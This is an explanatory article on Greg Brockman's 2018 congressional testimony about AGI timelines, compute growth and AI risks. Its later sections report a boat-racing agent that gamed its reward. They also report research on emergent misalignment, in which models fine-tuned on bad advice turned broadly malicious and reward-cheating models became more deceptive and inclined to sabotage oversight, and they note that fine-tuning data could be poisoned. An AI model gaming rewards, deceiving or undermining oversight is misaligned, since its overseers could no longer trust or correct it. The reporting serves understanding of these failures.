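# Greg Brockman's 2018 testimony to Congress on how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive

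## The hearing and what Brockman came to say

On 26 June 2018 Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of the AI research organisation OpenAI, told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive sooner than people commonly expected. By AGI he meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He gave no date, but argued that the computing power used for AI was growing so quickly that nobody could confidently rule out an early arrival. He asked governments to start measuring AI progress instead of relying on intuition. He had also testified about AI at a Senate hearing in 2016.

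### The room

Two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, the Subcommittee on Research and Technology and the Subcommittee on Energy, jointly held the hearing, titled "Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility". According to the committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018), a one-page notice from the majority staff, members were to learn about the state of the technology, the difference between narrow and general intelligence, and the research under way towards general intelligence.

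The members' opening statements were mostly about Chinese spending, jobs, privacy, supercomputers and the power grid. But Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican in the chair, distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific and usually limited tasks, from AGI, which would behave intelligently across a range of cognitive tasks. A machine that excels at poker, she said, could not parallel park a car. She addressed the timing in one sentence: "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems." The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the printed record of the hearing, contains no source for that estimate. She said that losing control of such machines sounded "farfetched", but acknowledged that scientists were discussing it.

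The first to testify was Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which studies and audits for Congress. He too thought general AI was decades away, if it came at all. The member whose views were closest to Brockman's was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s. Foster had recently worked through part of a tutorial for TensorFlow, a modern machine-learning toolkit. He found the algorithms similar to the ones he remembered, but the difference in computing power "breathtaking".

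Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and was a chief scientist at Google Cloud, also appeared, representing AI4ALL, a nonprofit she had co-founded to bring school students from underrepresented groups into AI research. Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had more than 40 years in the field, was also due to testify but missed the hearing because of a medical emergency. The committee printed his statement instead.

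### OpenAI and the spectrum of generality

OpenAI was then a San Francisco nonprofit less than three years old. Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, described its three arms. The capabilities arm built AI systems. The safety arm worked on techniques to make AGI-level systems do what their human operators intend, and had collaborated with Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind on systems that learn from people's preferences. The policy arm studied AGI's social consequences and briefed policymakers.

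Brockman explained modern AI through one technique, the artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by numerical weights. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, multiplied by their weights, and passes on a result. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output, so nobody has to write rules for recognising a dog, for example. The form in use dates from the 1980s, but Brockman said it took off only in 2012 because computers had not been fast enough before then. That year a team including Ilya Sutskever, later his co-founder, used ImageNet, the labelled image collection that Li had created, to train a network large enough to sort images far better than any rival method. By Brockman's figures, accuracy on a hard image benchmark rose from 75% in 2011 to about 98% in 2017, compared with roughly 95% for people.

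People usually distinguish narrow AI from general AI by how many tasks a system can do. Brockman also considered how difficult the tasks were, and argued that in practice the range and difficulty had increased together. To solve harder problems, researchers had supplied less knowledge by hand and let machines learn more for themselves, which made their methods easier to apply to other tasks. He described a spectrum that runs from programs written by people for a single problem, through the neural networks of 2018, to future systems that might carry out chemistry experiments, design drugs or direct thousands of self-driving cars across a city. He placed AGI further along, as a system that would start companies, make business deals and write books, and might also help with international disputes or even lawmaking.

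The picture is flawed because the meaning of "general" changes partway through. In 2018, it applied mostly to the training method. A network that could learn to recognise images could have learned speech instead, given the data, but learning one did not teach it the other. In his statement in the record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Carbonell compared a human driver with the software of a self-driving car. Someone who can drive a car can manage a small truck after a few awkward moments. The software may misjudge distances, braking and turning if moved to the truck, because the systems then in use had to start their training again for each task. Researchers also designed each network by hand for its task. Carbonell wanted to gradually reduce both limits, and he saw AGI as an aspiration that the field would approach one component at a time.

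Carbonell also disagreed with Brockman's statement to the subcommittees that all AI at the time was based on neural networks. He listed "AI = deep neural nets" as a myth, saying that neural networks were in their third wave and that many powerful systems mixed methods. Carbonell's description of the field in 2018 seems more accurate, but Brockman's view was a better guide to which technique would carry it forward, since the leading systems of 2026 are all large neural networks.

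### What counts as AGI

Randy Weber, the Texas Republican who chaired the energy subcommittee, read Brockman's definition back to him and asked what "most economically valuable work" was. The phrase can mean most of the work that has economic value, or the work that is worth the most. Brockman answered with examples, starting companies and cleaning up disaster sites, and conceded that the field had not entirely agreed on a definition. At the end of his written statement, he went further and called the post-AGI world "more of an arbitrary marker" than a destination.

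The definition is practical because it depends on what a system can do, so people can apply it without first settling what intelligence is. Comstock's and GAO's definitions both rely on similarity to human thinking, which is harder to check. But Brockman did not say what share of work would be enough, which humans the machine had to beat, or at what cost. Two careful observers could therefore disagree about whether a given system was AGI, and so about whether a forecast of its arrival had come true.

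After the hearing, Comstock sent the witnesses a written question about the best research path to AGI. In her reply, Li cautioned against making "AGI" the focus. She saw little consensus that a distinction between AGI and AI was necessary or even made sense. She thought it more important that AI was already affecting finance, criminal justice and health care.

What she offered in its place, both aloud and in writing, was "human-centered AI", which had three pillars:

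- AI should draw more on human intelligence, through closer work with neuroscience and cognitive science. An image-captioning program in her own laboratory had described a picture as a man riding a horse and failed to notice that both were statues.
- AI should enhance people's abilities and not replace them. Her group was working with Stanford Children's Hospital on sensors that track hand hygiene, since infections caught in hospital claim over 90,000 lives a year and the cause is often simple human error.
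- Concern for human impact should guide the work. She pointed to facial recognition software that recognised white male faces considerably more accurately than darker-skinned or female ones.

When Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, asked about diversity, Li said her own doomsday scenario was waking up in 20 years to find that the field's leaders and practitioners still lacked it.

Li's caution bears more on priorities than on dates. Machines could take over most paid work even if the term is imprecise, so her doubts about it don't weaken Brockman's forecast. The two did differ on priorities. Brockman agreed that bias, privacy and fairness needed serious attention, but he thought companies already had the strongest incentives to fix those problems, whereas AGI was neglected. Li's examples cast some doubt on his claim about incentives, because the face-recognition software she described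 was already in wide use despite its faults.

### The exhibit: OpenAI Five

The day before Brockman testified, OpenAI (2018) announced OpenAI Five, a set of neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete on a large map. Each player controls one character, called a "hero", and can see only the areas around their team's units and buildings. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 moves per game, whereas a chess game usually ends within 40 moves and a game of Go within 150. At each step it had around 1,000 valid actions to choose from, compared with an average of 35 in chess and 250 in Go.

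The networks learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. They started by playing at random and went on to play 180 years' worth of games every day, 80% of them against the current version and the rest against earlier ones. Brockman said that professionals have played for at least 12,000 hours over their careers, and that the system played about 100 times that much every day. His figure is roughly right, since 180 years is nearly 1.6 million hours, or about 130 times 12,000 hours.

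Researchers had expected planning far ahead to be the hard part. In training, a reward *n* moves in the future counts for γ^*n* of its full value, where γ is just below 1. With γ at 0.998, a reward loses half its weight after about 346 moves, or 46 seconds of play. OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997 during training, which extended that time to about five minutes. A scaled-up version of an existing algorithm, running on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores, was enough to plan this far ahead, though many in the field, including OpenAI, had believed it would need fundamentally new methods. This was central to Brockman's case because it suggested that more computing could solve problems people had expected to need future breakthroughs.

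Brockman somewhat oversold OpenAI Five. He wrote in his statement that the system had taught itself the rules of the game, but the engineers had written some of its behaviour by hand, including which items to buy and which skills to learn, and had built the reward largely from statistics that human players watch. He put the system at semi-professional level in one passage, but in another he listed five-a-side Dota in 2018 among the games in which neural networks could rival the top human players. Only the semi-professional claim fitted the evidence in June. The system had won two of its first three games against an amateur team and two of three against a semi-professional one, with a limited choice of heroes and without some features central to professional play.

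In August 2018, OpenAI's Dota system, OpenAI Five, won a best-of-three match against five very strong players, four of whom, OpenAI reported, had played professionally. It lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately picked it bad heroes. Later that month it played two games at The International, the Dota world championships, and lost both, one to paiN Gaming, which OpenAI ranked among the top 18 teams in the world, and the other to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

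On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it had trained for ten months and was the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esports game. OpenAI (2019) attributed the turnaround to one major change, an eightfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a system). The claim about rivalling top players therefore came true about ten months late, and it did so through more compute, as Brockman's argument would predict.

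The Dota system was still weak evidence about AGI. By the time of the OG match it had played some 45,000 years of Dota, and hardly any real job has a simulator that would allow that much practice. It also played with only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. When the team tried to train it on 25, it did not reach professional level in time. The training method had turned out to be more powerful than its makers expected, but the system it produced played only one video game. Brockman also briefly mentioned another network, which had learned from 7,000 books, and nobody asked about it. That network was the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, and it proved more important than the Dota system.

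### The testimony in order

Brockman's written statement, on pages 42 to 48 of the printed record, begins with OpenAI and its three arms, then covers narrow and general AI and the definition of AGI. He argues that AGI could arrive early, relying on a rapid rise in the compute used for the largest AI systems. He then describes a world after AGI with much faster economic and technological growth, sets out the dangers, and summarises the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles. He ends with two recommendations, on measuring progress and on laying foundations for international coordination. His five-minute spoken version (pages 40 and 41) follows much the same order but omits most of the material on life after AGI.

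Members' questions fill pages 59 to 79. The written answers Brockman sent after the hearing are on pages 97 to 104. They respond to questions from Comstock about research paths and malicious uses of AGI, from Neal Dunn of Florida about psychopathic machines and whether AI could act with compassion, and from Jacky Rosen of Nevada about training workers and biased data. Near the end of the hearing, Foster said he would also ask, for the record, where to find the best information on how quickly all this was coming, but the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed no such question. Foster's only question in the appendix is to Carbonell and Persons, about patents.

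## The argument from computing power, and how the forecast turned out

Brockman's own view of how quickly AGI might come depended on how fast one input to AI was growing. In his written statement, Brockman said that AI has three foundations: algorithms, data and compute. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Data was becoming less of a limit. New systems could learn from text that nobody had labelled, or could use compute to make their own data, as when a simulated robot practises inside a computer.
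2. Compute was becoming less of a limit too, because the amount behind the largest training runs (a training run is the process by which one model learns) was doubling every 3.5 months.
3. Nobody knew whether all this compute, plus the improvements in algorithms that researchers expected soon, would be enough for AGI, or whether AGI would need some future breakthrough.
4. So nobody could confidently rule out an early arrival.

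Brockman did not offer this as a prediction, and wrote that it "seems unwise to be too confident in either direction", whether that AGI was close or that it was far off.

In an exchange recorded by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked Brockman why his view of the timing differed from GAO's. Brockman said he didn't know GAO's report well enough to comment, and returned to the compute figures. He said that as long as hardware kept growing like this, "we're in a fog". Tim Persons of GAO answered that many people in the field were mildly sceptical. He said the problems were extremely complex, and human intelligence was hard to imitate when nobody had properly defined it.

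Persons described how hard the problem was and Brockman the resources available to solve it, but neither had an estimate of how much compute AGI would take. Persons's point about definitions is the weaker of his two, since neural networks learn from examples and developers can build them without first having a theory of intelligence. GAO's evidence was also ageing. Bill Foster pointed out that its experts had met a year earlier, and by OpenAI's figures the largest training runs had grown about tenfold in a year.

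### How OpenAI measured the trend

The figures came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a study published six weeks before the hearing. It estimated the compute used to produce well-known AI results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

The researchers had two ways of estimating the computation used in training, and both can be applied to AlexNet, the 2012 image network that Ilya Sutskever helped build. The first is to count the operations. Passing one image through AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations, and training on an image takes three times as much work as processing it. The network went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is a little over 0.005 petaflop/s-days. The second is to start from the hardware. AlexNet was trained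 for about five and a half days on two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations per second. OpenAI assumed that the cards ran at a third of their top speed, which gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The study's largest training run produced AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. It took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, some 320,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, which fits the 300,000-fold rise that Brockman quoted. That rise is about 18.2 doublings, which would take 5.3 years at 3.5 months each. This is close to the actual gap between the two systems, though Brockman called it six years. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate within a factor of two or three. Over 18 doublings, a threefold error would only move the doubling time to between 3.2 and 3.8 months.

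OpenAI later changed two of the numbers. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, which matches Brockman's testimony to Congress. It gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI compute and 18 months for Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. At the 18-month rate, Moore's law would have given only a 12-fold rise over the same period. OpenAI's corrected version gives 3.4 months for AI and two years for Moore's law, which cuts the 12-fold rise to 7-fold. The change to 3.4 months was just rounding, since the original chart already gave 3.43. Both changes make the growth in AI compute look slightly more extraordinary than Brockman said.

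More seriously, Brockman left out one of the causes the study named, researchers' willingness "to pay the economic cost". He credited only faster computers and better ways of using many of them at once. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, so some of the growth came from research groups' one-time move from tiny budgets to large ones.

### The five-year forecast

In his spoken statement, Brockman said that OpenAI expected the growth "to continue for the next five years", using only proven hardware. Doubling every 3.5 months for 60 months gives 17.1 doublings, or growth of about 145,000 times. He compared the growth to a phone battery that lasts a day, then 800 years, and five years later 100 million years. These figures are roughly right, since 300,000 days is about 820 years, and 145,000 times that is about 119 million years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the forecast implies a training run of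 about 2.3 × 10^28 operations by the middle of 2023.

Brockman made a weaker claim in his written statement. He wrote that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, but for the next five years it expected only "substantial increases in compute each year", with no rate given. OpenAI was more cautious still in its study, saying only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. The claim Brockman made to the members in person was the strongest of the three, and it is also the easiest to check.

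The forecast was far too high. The largest training run of publicly known size was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, says compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Working back two years from Grok 4 at that rate gives about 2 × 10^25 operations for mid-2023, less than a thousandth of the forecast.

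| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 0.0058 | 5 × 10^17 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 1,860 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Leading language model, mid-2023 (worked back from Grok 4) | about 230,000 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | about 5.8 million | 5 × 10^26 |
| Brockman's spoken forecast for mid-2023 | about 270 million | 2.3 × 10^28 |

Grok 4 came two years after the deadline and used only about 2% of the forecast amount of compute. OpenAI has not said how much compute went into GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics processors. If each processor could do 2,500 trillion operations per second and achieved a third of that, the fraction OpenAI's study assumed, 100,000 of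 them would need about nine years to reach the forecast 2.3 × 10^28 operations. So Astra very probably fell short too. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold each year from Grok 4's size, they will reach the forecast size around the end of 2027, four and a half years late.

Following Epoch AI's trend back five years from Grok 4, to the middle of 2020, gives 1.6 × 10^23 operations, the same size as AlphaGo Zero's training run in 2017. The comparison is rough because the trend covers only language models, but it suggests that they took almost three years to match the computing power used to train a single Go program. Brockman's forecast went wrong by starting from AlphaGo Zero, which looks like an unusually large run for its time, and assuming that the same steep growth would continue.

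### What it would have cost

Two weeks after the hearing, Ryan Carey estimated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) how long anyone could afford this growth in computing power. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. The price of compute was falling tenfold every four to 12 years, but the compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold every year, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey estimated that a technology company could spend perhaps $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend perhaps $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. If costs kept rising at that rate, companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six.

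Carey quoted Brockman's five-year claim in a footnote and called it "a bold prediction according to my models". On Carey's assumptions, a run 145,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero would have cost between $80 billion and $560 billion in 2023. Cheaper specialised chips could have made the forecast achievable. Carey estimated that a thousandfold fall in price beyond the usual trend would let the growth in computing continue for another three to four years, and Brockman wrote that OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI hardware. Prices did not fall that far. Since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year.

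Carey's objection was right, and it rested on publicly available numbers that Brockman could also have used. OpenAI's study offered a partial reply, which was that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that capital spending on AI alone is now approaching $1 trillion a year. The industry is therefore spending on the scale that OpenAI treated as a distant limit, although most of that money does not go into any single training run. Its training runs are still well below the forecast.

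Growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs may slow further. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year, half the rate of those runs. The leading companies can grow faster than the supply for a while by buying a larger share of the chips, but once they are buying most of the chips, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make more.

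Carey also tried to estimate how much compute AGI might need, which neither Brockman nor Persons had done at the hearing. One yardstick was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, since a program that learned as efficiently as a child should by then be about as capable as an adult. With a middling estimate of the brain's processing power, this came to about 7 million petaflop/s-days. Training Grok 4 took about 5.8 million. The two figures are close, but that proves little because published estimates of the brain's processing power differ by a factor of more than 100 billion. If the lowest estimate is right, AI had already passed this threshold in 2018.

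### Whether the argument needed the forecast

Brockman concluded only that early AGI could not be ruled out, and slower growth in computing power doesn't overturn that. The computing power used in the largest known training run still grew about 3,000-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4.

A deeper objection is that fast growth in compute might be a bad sign for AI progress. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel named Brockman among those who had used the trend to argue that AGI might be near. Garfinkel pointed out that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, then the progress they had seen had also taken more compute than they realised, and each unit of compute was producing less progress. Such fast growth was also likely to end sooner. He noted that in other fields, people usually treat a rapid rise in research spending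 as a reason to worry about future progress. The pharmaceutical industry's research spending has grown exponentially, while its rate of new drugs has stayed about the same.

This seems logically correct. No one can tell from a graph of compute how close AGI is without some idea of how much compute is enough, and Brockman admitted that he did not have one. He had a handful of cases such as OpenAI Five, and was betting that more compute would keep producing similar results.

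Growth in compute slowed, as Garfinkel expected, but without the disappointing progress that was supposed to come with it. Better algorithms are a large part of the reason. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, a year later with an eighth of the compute. In translation, a network design called the transformer used 61 times less compute to beat a system from three years earlier. Transformers later became the basis of OpenAI's GPT models. They were a year old when Brockman testified, and OpenAI's 2018 study listed the paper that introduced them, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, among important results that had needed little compute.

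More recently, companies have trained "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of AI ability, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without this training. These gains fit Brockman's argument, since he had allowed for "near-term improvements in algorithmic understanding", but he made compute sound more decisive than it turned out to be.

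His claim that data and compute were ceasing to be bottlenecks also needs qualifying. In the Stratechery interview he called OpenAI "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to drop whole products, including its video generator, Sora. In April 2026 he told Alex Kantrowitz that models had improved most on tasks a computer can grade, such as mathematics and programming. It was harder to teach them to write a good poem, because poems are much harder to grade. So although there was plenty of text to learn from, useful feedback was still scarce for some kinds of work.

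The argument's other weakness is its modest conclusion. Even if AGI does not appear by 2060, it will still be true that nobody could rule it out in 2018. The statement was worth making mainly because others at the hearing, including the chair, were treating it as settled that AGI was decades away.

### Has AGI arrived?

Brockman now thinks AGI has more or less arrived. In the April interview, published in full in Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said he was "70-80% there" and expected AGI "within the next couple of years". On 3 September, Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he considered Astra to qualify. He was less definite in the Stratechery interview, recorded before Astra's release. 卜's Chinese account of that interview, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, has him saying that the previous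 model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in a sense the AGI era had already begun. IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), dated 15 September, reports that he repeated the claim about a new era to the investment firm a16z.

A good deal of evidence supports this claim, though as president of OpenAI he has an obvious interest in making it. He told Kantrowitz that around December 2025 new models went from handling about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. A website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to code now took a single request. A physicist gave OpenAI's model a problem he had been working on for some time, and it produced a solution 12 hours later. Astra can also operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, so it can use programs not designed to connect to an AI.

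This may not meet the definition Brockman gave Congress, which covered most economically valuable work, including physical jobs such as cleaning up disaster sites. By April 2026 he was describing AGI as a system that could do "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer". This is a much easier test, because much paid work does not happen at a computer. Fei-Fei Li told the hearing that an intensive-care nurse does hundreds of different tasks in a shift, and an AI that did all the typing would still leave most of them to the nurse. The definition also required AGI to be "highly autonomous", but in April Brockman compared the AI researcher that OpenAI was building to a junior colleague, who will probably go down a useless path if left alone too long.

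The tasks that Brockman listed in 2018 as the "next step", well short of AGI, show the same unevenness. One was helping to design software and hardware, which AI now does. An OpenAI engineer can give a model a design document and get back working code that the model has tested and improved, and the company reportedly used AI to help design its own chip. The list also included better drugs, but in April he still described creative breakthroughs in drug discovery as something to come. Surgery more precise than any human surgeon's would need great physical skill, and he described robotics as "still a little bit in the research phase".

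AGI had probably not arrived by December 2026 under the definition Brockman gave in 2018, though it is at least arguable that it had for work done on a computer. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI was here, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". GAO's forecast of "decades if at all" has not been disproved, since only eight years have passed, but it looks much too long, and Brockman was right to tell Congress not to rely on it.

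## The dangers Brockman described and the pledges he made for OpenAI

Brockman cared about timing partly because of AGI's potential to cause rapid change, which his written statement called its "core danger". He thought people could end up somewhere undesirable before they realised where they were heading. He expected the world after AGI to differ more from 2018 than 2018 did from the 1500s.

Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked how seriously to take the worst-case scenarios. According to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress, Brockman replied that thinking about AGI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. He said that nobody could have pictured Uber back then, and that the internet's builders forgot about security, which people spent 30 years trying to fix. He asked Veasey to imagine that 60- or 70-year history happening on "a much more compressed timescale".

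The comparison makes his point better than the prepared testimony does. Insecure software did a lot of damage, but engineers had decades to patch it while the internet was still spreading. If the spread took only a few years, the same mistakes would reach everyone before anyone had fixed them. So speed is perhaps dangerous mainly because it makes other mistakes harder to correct. Brockman wasn't entirely consistent about this. Earlier in the hearing, when Daniel Lipinski asked about jobs, Brockman said people always overestimate how much rapid change a new technology can bring in the short term.

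In his oral statement, Brockman named three dangers. Machines might pursue goals their operators specified badly, malicious people might subvert systems already in use, and the economy might grow out of control "for its own sake" without improving human lives.

### Badly specified goals: the boat race

After the hearing, Neal Dunn asked whether people would create an algorithm that overrides its data. Brockman answered by describing an OpenAI experiment that went wrong. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the experiment in more detail.

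CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, though most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's researchers trained a program to maximise the score, assuming that this would teach it to race well. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

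The fault lay in the points, which were what researchers call shaping rewards. A program receives these along the way so that it can start learning before it reaches the finish. As DeepMind (2020) explains, such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each reward equals the change in some measure of how good the current position is, such as the distance covered along the course. A boat that circled back to where it started would then lose on one half of the lap whatever it gained on the other, so its total reward would be zero. The targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap, so the boat scored more by circling than by racing.

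Brockman told Dunn that the algorithm had found an unexpected way to reach the goal it was given, rather than ignoring its data. He said that writing the "spirit of the game" into a formal goal is much harder than writing down the score. His written statement includes a similar example from finance, the 2008 collapse of the bank Bear Stearns, which he blamed on the blind pursuit of a poorly specified goal.

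In 2016 OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and feedback, but conceded that these might have shortcomings too. Brockman pointed Dunn to OpenAI's work with DeepMind on learning from human preferences, a technique that later became a standard part of training chatbots. The boat race is a toy case that doesn't show how much harm a badly specified goal could do in the real world, but it does show that the problem can arise without malice or great intelligence.

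### Norman and emergent misalignment

Dunn also asked how confidently anyone could guarantee against psychopathic AIs "such as MIT's Norman", a program that wrote captions for images. According to MIT Media Lab's *Norman*, researchers trained the program on captions from a Reddit forum devoted to death. They then compared its captions for Rorschach inkblots, which psychologists use to look for thought disorders, with those of an ordinary captioning program. Many of Norman's captions were frightening, which is unsurprising because an inkblot has no correct caption and the program could only produce the kind it had learned.

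MIT called Norman the "world's first psychopath AI" but presented it as a lesson about biased data. In his reply, printed by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Brockman warned against taking Norman as evidence that "psychopath-like properties might be emergent in AI systems". He wrote that antisocial behaviour could result from deliberate or inadvertent training, and that Norman's training was deliberate.

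In 2025 researchers found something that looks a lot like an emergent psychopath. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, on bad examples of one narrow kind can make a language model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. One of the main studies, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), came from OpenAI itself. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they also generated correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these sets and asked each copy 44 test questions, counting an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

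Training on correct advice did no harm, but wrong advice in any of the fields produced broad misalignment. The researchers trained one copy only on bad advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into separate features. The feature with the most control over misalignment responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. This is probably because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and playing a bad character is an easy way to produce bad advice but also brings in the character's other habits.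 In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening a single feature, and traced the features to web texts about villains and domination.

None of this contradicts what Brockman wrote about Norman, which learned from grim captions and produced grim captions, so its behavior was not emergent. His broader claim, that an AI system's "values" come from its learning procedure and training environment, also fits the newer results, because the models misbehaved only after bad training. The research does undermine a reassuring conclusion Dunn could easily have drawn, that an AI will turn antisocial only if someone trains it on antisocial material. A developer screening training data for violence and hatred would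 probably miss a file of subtly wrong advice about brakes.

The effect is also inconsistent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six fine-tuned versions of two smaller models became significantly misaligned, on 18% of answers. Mixing in ordinary chat data had suppressed the effect in the rest. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied between test questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds that some harmful examples do more damage than others, depending on the model. The effect can also be easy to reverse. After a copy of GPT-4o became misaligned from training on insecure code, Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. They cautioned that other kinds of misalignment might be harder to reverse.

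One of their preliminary results connects Norman with the boat race. They tested models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems, collecting the reward without solving them. The models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. A badly specified goal may therefore affect a system's behavior far beyond the original task.

### Attackers, runaway growth and a military race

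Brockman gave the members examples of malicious use. Researchers could already print a patch that made a computer vision system mistake one object for another, and someone could stick one on a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. A hacker might take over a fleet of such cars. He said security failures had until then mostly compromised people's privacy, but failures in systems like these could injure them.

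Barbara Comstock asked in writing whether AGI could cause more havoc than the data breaches at Equifax, Yahoo and the government's Office of Personnel Management. Without making the comparison, Brockman replied that advanced AI might raise the risk of attacks, make their source harder to identify and lower the barriers to carrying them out. He referred her to a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had co-written. Bill Foster had stayed up "way too late" reading it the night before the hearing and told his colleagues that "it is real". Wang and colleagues have since pointed out that an attacker could exploit emergent misalignment by slipping wrong but innocent-looking answers into the data that a company uses for fine-tuning.

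Brockman explained the runaway economy least. In his written statement, he asked whether everyone would remain a meaningful actor in society, or only people in countries with powerful AGI, or only those who own a share in it. He did not describe how growth would escape human control. By the time he answered Veasey, he was describing his third risk as the question of who owns the technology and what values it has. That question is easier to discuss, and OpenAI's own conduct is directly relevant to it.

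Brockman warned only in writing that a military race would put pressure on countries to deploy an AGI without properly checking that it was safe. During questions, Randy Weber asked all three witnesses for a yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in "a really bad spot", and Brockman said yes. A country can want to lead without racing recklessly, but the fear of falling behind drives arms races, and the members in the room heard him endorse that fear without hearing his warning. OpenAI has since made a deal with the Pentagon and, The Decoder notes, faced criticism for it.

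### Time for safety

At the hearing, Brockman presented the OpenAI Charter as the answer to these dangers. He summarised three of its four sections. The one he left out, on technical leadership, says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. This is in tension with the other three, because a laboratory that has to stay ahead has a reason to hurry.

Brockman told the members that OpenAI refused "a race to the bottom on safety", and wrote that any AGI project should leave enough time to get safety right. But he told Weber that he didn't think "we have much ability to change the timeline". OpenAI had taken a different view by 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for independent audits before new releases and suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their compute grew.

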